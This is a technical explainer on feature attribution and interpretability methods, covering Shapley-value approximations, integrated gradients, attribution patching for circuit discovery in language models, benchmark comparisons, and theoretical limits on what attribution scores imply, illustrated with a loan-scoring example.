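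KernelSHAP uses regression instead, much as LIME does. It fits an additive model g(S) = v(∅) + Σ φᵢ, summing over the parts in S, and chooses the shares that minimise

Σ over S of π(S) [v(S) − g(S)]², with π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The fit must match the empty group and the full group exactly. If it includes every group, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, a result that Janzing and colleagues trace to work by Charnes and coauthors in 1988. In practice, KernelSHAP samples the groups. The weights favour very small and very large groups: with ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five.

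On the loan application, KernelSHAP's fit has to pass through 60 and 30, so it predicts 45 when one figure is wrong, while the real score is 50. The ordinary least-squares fit with the same weights has half the error. Matching the total exactly makes KernelSHAP less accurate on single corrections, the cases that matter to someone with time for only one repair.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for models made of decision trees, which reach an output through a series of tests on the features. If a feature is present, the algorithm follows the branch that matches its value. If the feature is absent, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples took each. Additivity then lets it work out the shares for each tree and add them up. Kumar and colleagues class this as a way of estimating conditional averages, but it gives zero to any feature that appears in none of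 the trees. It would give the bank's postcode zero, for example, whereas the exact conditional version gives −6.67. A later form of TreeSHAP uses marginal averages instead. Two sets of "SHAP values" for the same model can therefore differ because of the definition, the approximation, or both.

Even these methods can be too slow for a company that has to explain a payment decision in milliseconds. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict the shares directly, so each explanation takes one extra model run. They did this for eight versions of the Shapley value, so that differences between the versions would not come from different algorithms. When they tested the versions with fraud analysts, none improved the analysts' accuracy.

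### Reporting interactions separately

Very different models can produce the same pair of equal shares. In each row below, two errors together reduce a score from 60 to 30, and Shapley's rule gives each error a share of −15.

| Score with one error | Score with both | Interaction | Gain from correcting one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | −30 | 30 |

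The middle row is the bank's model. In the bottom row, neither error does any harm alone, so correcting either one recovers everything. The shares hide these differences, and an interaction index is a way of reporting them. For two parts i and j, it starts from the quantity

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is their interaction when the parts in S are present. The Shapley interaction index averages this over groups S that contain neither i nor j, with weights |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. With only two parts, S can only be empty, and the index for the loan is 30 − 50 − 50 + 60 = −10.

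Adding the postcode under the conditional version gives an index of +15 for income and postcode. The index is positive because the two carry the same information, so together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. The index for income and debt shrinks from −10 to −5 because income adds nothing once the postcode is present. An analyst who saw the +15 would know that the shares of −6.67 for income and postcode are one effect split between two columns.

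Interaction indices make the results longer as well as slower to compute. Twenty features have 190 pairs, and a list of pairs can still leave out effects that need three or more features. Some indices, such as the Shapley interaction index, fold those effects into the pairs, while others report them separately.

### Whether the axioms suit explanations

The axioms describe a fair way to divide a payout among players, and an explanation may not need to meet the same conditions. Kumar and colleagues are most critical of additivity. Adding two games together has no clear meaning in most explanations, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without additivity, however, the other axioms would allow many other divisions, including one that splits the interaction effects by a completely different rule.

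Their example of the problem is a model that multiplies two independent inputs, each with an average of zero. For the input (1, 30), the output is 30 and each feature gets 15, although one value is thirty times the other. With either feature absent, the average output is 0, so the whole 30 comes from the two features together, and the symmetry rule splits it equally regardless of the size of each input.

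Additivity is a reasonable requirement because many models are sums, such as the collections of trees that TreeSHAP explains, and it would be odd if a feature's share for the whole model differed from the sum of its shares for the trees. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful shares in a linear model. The equal split in the multiplication example is also defensible as bookkeeping, since removing either feature takes away the entire 30, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes 15 as the strength of each feature's own effect.

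Symmetry has caused a separate dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2. The model treats the inputs alike, but they can get different shares when both are 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, the first gets 0.1 and the second 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the question is why the output differs from its average, and that the more unusual value explains more of the difference. This is a good answer if the user asked that question, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model treats its two inputs.

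Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want an explanation in the form of a sum. In an example they take from research on how people explain things, a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. Suppose a beetle with both mutations grows up at the right temperature. People prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If long wings count as 1, short wings as 0, and an absent cause as one that did not occur, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking matches people's preference, but the two values of 1/6 don't show that either mutation was enough without the other, so that removing just one would change nothing.

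### When irrelevant features get the larger share

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their coauthors have made the more radical objection that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order even when calculated exactly. They judge the ranking by a logical definition of relevance set out in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023). A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

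*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. But if all four inputs are equally common, x₁ gets a share of 0 and x₂ gets 1/4. The two features are independent, so switching between the marginal and conditional versions doesn't change these shares. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) had already extended the objection beyond models with yes-or-no outputs, and the 2026 paper includes examples with continuous inputs and outputs.

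The result follows from averaging. The share in this example is the average of four comparisons, one with each possible input:

| Compared with | Output there | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | +1/2 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3/4** | **0** | **+1/4** |

The first feature matters in two of the comparisons, but in opposite directions, so its effects cancel. Raskutti and colleagues warn that, in general, a Shapley value of zero does not show that a feature contributed nothing. Reporting the separate comparisons would reveal the cancellation but would not remove the objection entirely, since x₂ still gets twice as much as x₁ in the comparison with (0, 0).

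One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees this output, while Shapley values divide the difference between this output and another. In the comparison with (0, 0), changing x₂ alone raises the output from −1/2 to 3/2, and a division of the difference can reasonably reflect that. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and answer that a feature with no bearing on the prediction should get no importance. They add that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. Their argument is strong when someone uses the scores to decide what to change, but much weaker when someone only wants an account of the difference from the average.

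Shapley values can also give a redundant feature too much credit. *MinShap* (2026) shows this for features that predict an outcome across a whole dataset, using a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction, but it still gets a share of 1/3 out of a total of 3 because it is informative in the orders where it is added first. Anyone using Shapley values to decide which features to keep would overrate X₁.

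In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva and his coauthors argue for giving up existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but keeping Shapley values with a different value function. The new v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as the critics want.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. They measured agreement between the two methods' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small iris dataset, about 0.2 or lower on several larger datasets, and close to 0 on the digits. The two methods therefore produce different rankings in practice, but the comparison does not establish which ranking is more useful. For complex models, the new method also checks its guarantees only on a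 sample of inputs, because checking all of them would take too long.

The change would do little to help the bank choose repairs. If we use only the two income and two debt figures in the original table, either false figure alone guarantees refusal at a pass mark of 60, but at 40 only both together do. The new scores are 1/2 for each figure in both cases, the same tie that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found when they divided credit for decisions. The logical approach can separate the two cases with another tool, which Létoffé and colleagues call contrastive explanations. Like the sets that Fernández-Loría and colleagues proposed, these are the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the decision.

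## Estimating contributions from gradients

Removal effects and Shapley values both require running a system many times with different parts changed. Gradients take far less computation. The gradient of an output with respect to some value is the rate at which the output would change if that value changed very slightly. Training a neural network uses gradients, so standard software already computes them. After a forward pass turns the input into an output, one backward pass gives the gradient for every feature and every internal value.

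In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient. Multiplying it by the feature's distance from its reference value gives exactly the change that the feature makes. Most models are not linear, and there the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with the function

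f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. Suppose the input is 2 and the reference is 0. The output is 1 and the reference output is 0, so x accounts for the whole difference. But the gradient at 2 is 0, and so is any score that multiplies by it. A bank's model behaves like this if it stops rewarding income above some level. An applicant with a very high income would get a gradient of zero for income, even if that income was the only reason for the approval.

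### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the reference x′ to the input x, along a straight line. Feature i gets the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the example, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

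The scores always satisfy completeness, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change between the two ends. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points along the path instead of solving the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 points.

The score still depends on the reference. If the reference is 1 instead of 0, the score for x = 2 falls to 0, because f has the same value at 1 and 2. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture, on which a model's score for any label is usually close to zero. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a pixel that is black in the photograph gets a score of zero no matter how much the model relies on it being dark.

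The attributions also depend on the path, as the refused loan shows. Let a and b measure how much of the income error and the debt error is present, from 0 for the correct figure to 1 for the false one, and suppose the score is 60 − 10a − 10b − 10ab. This formula matches all four scores in the original table. The gradient for a is −10 − 10b, which is −10 on the ordinary application and −20 on the refused one. Along the straight line, a and b increase together, and the average gradient is −15 for each error. If the path introduces the whole income error before any of the debt error, the income error is assigned −10 and the debt error −20.

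Shapley values average over all such one-at-a-time paths, so the two methods agree here, but they can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x₁ and zero to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. The zero for x₂ is riskier for anyone considering which feature to remove, because setting x₂ back to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

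They defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves that each of four different sets of conditions uniquely identifies the method.

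### Scoring every component at once

The same shortcut works inside a model, where activation patching needs a separate run for each part it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks, so testing them all would take that many runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all of these effects together:

estimated effect = (value in the other run − value in this run) × gradient in this run

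Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the formula to connections. For a connection from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored every connection with just two forward passes and one backward pass, and on average recovered known circuits better than earlier methods did.

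The estimate has the same flaw as the gradient, which measures the slope at only one point. Suppose f is the part of a model that comes after some component, and the component's value is 2 on a working prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Patching in the 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so attribution patching predicts a change of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The gradient in the corrupted run is 1, so starting from that run gives a predicted gain of 2, twice the true gain.

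False zeros of this kind are a practical problem. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching can miss important components, although it still did better than every other fast approximation they tried. It fails completely in one common setup, where researchers measure a patch's effect by how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. Before any patch, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every component gets a score of zero.

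Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the solution from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. With z and z′ for the numerical codes of the clean and corrupted prompts, and L for a loss that rises as the behaviour gets worse, the connection from u to v gets

(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v)

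where k runs from 1 to m. They found that m = 5 was enough. In the toy example, if the component's value moves evenly with the blend, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient of f is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the predicted change in output is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. The true change is −1.

The improvement is less clear in real networks. Blending whole prompts saves compute because each step serves every connection, but it also changes every other value in the model at the same time. Patching a single connection does not, so the completeness guarantee no longer applies. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's. However, its scores correlated better with true patching effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and it was generally better at identifying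 the top 50 or so connections.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. Plain attribution patching was off by 15% to 22% on the names task and by 42% to 69% on factual prompts with one word replaced at random. Averaging the gradient at ten points along each head's own path cut the error from 18% to 3% for names in GPT-2 small, but only from 69% to 64% for facts in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. This version follows the right path for each head but requires a separate calculation for each, which they estimate takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

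Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component. The standard correction for a curved function adds half its curvature times the square of the distance moved. Zhang and Wang compute this correction for the whole downstream network with one more backward pass. If it is large compared with the original estimate, that estimate may be unreliable, so they propose estimating every component's contribution first and correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. On the names task in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate, with 28% of the computation.

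One head in that model, which helps detect the repeated name, has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Corrections can also overshoot. On the same task in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the path into smaller steps reduced it, to 18%. In the toy function, the correction does nothing because the slope and curvature are both zero at x = 2.

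### From scores to circuits

Researchers mostly use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. They rank the connections by score, keep the top few per cent, and drop any that no longer link the input to the output. To test the circuit, they run the clean prompt but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that it recovers, measured on the same scale as single patches. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

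The highest-scoring connections can fail this test badly. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP tended to select heads without anything that fed into them. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP block. EAP's circuits overlap heavily with ones researchers have worked out by hand, so a circuit can look nearly right and still be unfaithful because it lacks a few essential connections.

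The larger difficulty is that each score describes one change on its own, while the test changes thousands of connections together. ACDC, an older and slower method, removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent only if performance stays close to the full model's, so it tests each connection with the earlier removals in place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the two methods on circuits of the same size. In the four largest of its five models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC to produce a faithful circuit. Its speed is still a major advantage, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default.

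### Results on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, lets researchers compare such methods on the same tasks. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its circuit track, which uses four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. It then reports two numbers:

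- **CPR** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's level. Lower is better, and random scores get about 0.7.

CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits parts that push the model away from the right answer can outperform the full model. CPR is therefore useful for finding the parts that help, while CMD is useful for explaining what the model actually does, including its mistakes.

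Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark's public test in 2026 on six combinations of model and task. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD:

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Multi-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
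| Gemma-2 2B, names | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

Their multi-step correction beats both older methods on both measures in five of the six rows. EAP-IG beats EAP on CPR in every row, but loses to it on CMD in all three Gemma rows. In the private test results that Arad and colleagues report, EAP-IG also had the higher CPR in all 11 combinations, but on CMD it won four, tied four and lost three. So EAP-IG is better than EAP at finding helpful parts, as is commonly thought, but it is much less clearly better at describing the whole computation.

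Combining methods also works well. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes the leading entry on CPR, which averages scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which connections the model does not need. On the private test, it scored 2.43 for names in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another entry discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD was among the best on most tasks, but it was worse than EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama, at 0.45 compared with 0.14.

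Better estimates of individual patching effects don't guarantee better circuits. In the results Arad and colleagues list, exact patching, which has no approximation error, beat EAP-IG on CPR for names in GPT-2 small (2.30 to 1.85) but lost on both Qwen tasks (1.21 to 1.63 and 0.85 to 1.16).

Whether a method scores whole components or the connections between them can matter more than how it averages gradients. Owusu and colleagues studied how irrelevant numbers sway the estimates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With faithfulness capped at 1, circuits chosen by scoring whole components had a CPR of 0.36 to 0.71, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for circuits chosen by scoring connections with EAP-IG.

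### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A faithful circuit may still poorly describe how a model does a particular task. It might change from one example to the next, or it might consist of parts that the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both possibilities on six tasks, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

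For each task, they took 1,000 examples and found a circuit for each example, made up of the top 10% of parts by score. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They also repeated everything with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that MIB works only at the coarser level of heads and MLP blocks.

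To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covered. To measure specificity, they removed a circuit by setting its parts to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the drop from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Scoring method | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap |
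|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage to a task as removing its own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing the removed parts with average values instead of zeros gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the pattern.

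The lack of specificity arises partly because the circuits draw mostly on a small set of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 of them. In the Gemma models, more than 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so its circuits for any two tasks must share most of their components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

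There were exceptions at both levels. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. At the neuron level, removing the circuit for the names task did not change performance on that task.

The scoring method also had a large effect on which components ended up in a circuit. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no parts in common. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Similarity between circuits for two tasks may therefore come from the scoring method, so it is weak evidence that a model solves both tasks in the same way.

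Larger models also show specialised neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fell into four groups: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Tasks in the same group shared 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different groups. Patching one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its group and by 2.5% on tasks in other groups. These neurons seem to specialise in a kind of task more than in a single task. The study ranked neurons over whole tasks, so it doesn't establish whether the same neurons matter in every example.

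An engineer investigating one wrong answer would need scores from the failed run itself, because in Li and Subramani's models, a list of the neurons that usually matter for a task would typically omit about 96% of the top-scoring neurons for any particular example. Whether the neurons with high scores are good places to edit is a separate question.

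## What an attribution score does and does not imply

The conditions that define attribution scores do not support the conclusion that raising a feature with a large positive score would raise the output, or that a feature with a score near zero can be left alone, though people usually draw these conclusions. In the earlier two-feature example, the feature that guaranteed the output got a Shapley value of zero, and the irrelevant one got a positive value.

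The sign of a score can mislead even when the model is linear. Suppose a bank's model adds one point for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £10,000 less than the reference applicant. Income gets a score of −10, yet raising it would raise the applicant's total. The sign depends partly on whether the applicant's income is above or below the reference. Dividing the score by the income difference, which is −10 in thousands of pounds, recovers the model's coefficient of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no such correction works in general for more flexible models.

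### Why the score leaves the question open

Their theorem concerns small changes: how does the output behave if one feature moves by up to some amount δ while the others stay fixed? It has four premises:

1. The attribution method is complete, with the average output over the references as the reference output.
2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone.
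3. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does within δ of the input, the class also contains models that do the same there and follow different straight lines further out.
4. Some of the references lie outside that neighbourhood.

Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP meet the first two premises. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave the proof to later work. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the third premise. The fourth usually holds because a reference such as a black image or an all-zero input is far from most real inputs. If the references are training examples, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough to meet the fourth premise.

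A single feature z is enough to show the problem. Take a reference of 0, an input of 1 and two models:

| | z² − z | z − z² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference, z = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, z = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for z | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at z = 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Output at z = 1.1 | +0.11 | −0.11 |

Completeness requires z's attribution to equal the whole difference between the outputs at 1 and 0, which is zero in both models. But a small increase in z raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

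Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from the score alone, whether raising the feature would raise the output. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when the true answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model where the rule does worst. If a score of zero leads to "yes" with probability p, it does so for both models in the table, so the sensitivity is at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p. The theorem extends this to every rule and to any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart:

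specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well. A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1/2 each, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The proof constructs pairs like the one in the table for any local behaviour. When a model has one feature, the score is the output at the input minus the average output over the references. Two credit models could give the same output for every income within £2,000 of an applicant's, including 50 points for the applicant, but differ enough on distant incomes that their averages over the references are 30 and 70. Income would then get +20 under one model and −20 under the other, though a small pay rise would have the same effect under both. Changing a model's outputs outside the neighbourhood can therefore produce any score with any local behaviour. Linearity extends this to models with many features,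 because in a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the other features cannot alter this one's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the inference they criticise. Liu and coauthors, who studied the eligibility rules of cancer trials, took Shapley values near zero to mean that those rules had no effect on the survival results. The theorem is about features with a range of values, whereas a trial either applies a rule or drops it. The inference is still unsafe for such rules because opposite effects can cancel. Recomputing the results without the rule would show whether it had an effect.

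### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether networks trained on real data behave better than the theorem's constructed examples. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed scores for 20 examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. For images, each feature was a single pixel.

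These runs showed whether the output was higher on average after an increase in the feature than after a decrease, and whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of a comparison sample. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, some simpler methods sometimes did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

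The test of direction was unnecessarily harsh. It predicted a rise whenever the score exceeded a threshold, without dividing the score by the distance from the reference. With data centred on zero and a reference of zero, this rule would do badly even on a linear model, because many of the values lie below the reference. This may partly explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum. Other researchers have read scores in the same way, so the test is relevant to practice, but it probably understates how much information the scores contain. This objection does not apply to the theorem, which covers every rule for reading a score, including rules that divide by the distance.

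### How much the theorem rules out

A rule can fail the theorem's standard because of a single model, so the result does not show how often a user would go wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a family of models far too simple to meet the third premise. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/2. Suppose the references average 0 and their squares average between 1/2 and 1. The score is then a(1 − E[X²]) − 1, which is positive only when a is above some number greater than 2. The score is therefore negative while the slope is positive for every a between 1/2 and 2, a range that contains about 29% of draws. Because the input is above the average reference, dividing the score by the distance between them would not change its sign.

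Restricting the models does help if the restriction is strong enough. A limit on how steeply the output can change is too weak, but requiring the model to be linear is sufficient. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, cover the cases in between. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to unused features. For a smooth model, they show that any such method's scores equal

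gradient × (input − reference) + remainder

If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's maximum curvature. Scores are therefore a good guide to the slope of a nearly linear model. If the model is sharply curved, the remainder can cancel the gradient term completely, as it does for z² − z, where the gradient term is +1 and the remainder is −1.

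Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient alone is sufficient to answer the question when the change is small enough. But how small it must be depends on the model, and applicants and engineers usually want to know about larger changes.

The most practical response to the theorem, for anyone who can run the model, is to change the feature and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, and they estimate how many runs it takes when the user does not know where to look. Suppose ten features can each vary by 5%, there is a limit to how steeply the model's output can change, and the user wants to detect any change of more than 1% in the output. About 20,000 runs would detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach soon becomes impractical. A proposed repair is usually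 much more specific, though. For example, the bank needs only one extra run to learn how an applicant would score with the correct income.

### Equally good models, different rankings

A bank that retrains its model every few months has a further problem, because models that predict about equally well can rely on different features. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

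*CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares good decision trees with a mixed group of good models of several types, trained for the same task. In one task, the importance of having no prior offences, scored from 0 to 1, was close to either 0 or 1 in most of the trees but often between 0.25 and 0.6 in the mixed group. On every dataset, the choice of model type affected which features mattered most, though to varying degrees.

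Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that correlated features set a limit on what any ranking can do. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher score in the model.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
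- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up. "Faithful" requires only agreement with a model's scores, which may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

Suppose the bank's training data contains income twice, in identical columns A and B. One training run produces a model that uses only A, and another run, with a different random seed, produces a model that uses only B. Each applicant in the data gets the same credit score from both models, so the models are equally accurate. Marginal Shapley values attribute all of income's contribution to A in the first model and to B in the second. A complete ranking must put one column above the other. A complete ranking that is also stable puts the same column higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

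The general proof is just as short, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. It applies whenever two models from the same training procedure rank a pair of features in opposite orders. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside any model produces an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. In practice, it matters whether training actually produces both models, and that depends partly on the method.

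Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) identifies this sequence as one cause of unstable rankings. When two features are correlated, the one used first takes most of the signal they share. An idealised formula, 1/(1 − ρ²) for a correlation of ρ, predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the trees will use the first feature 5.3 times as often as the other. Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. In a random forest, which trains its trees separately, the credit evens out between the two features as the number of trees grows.

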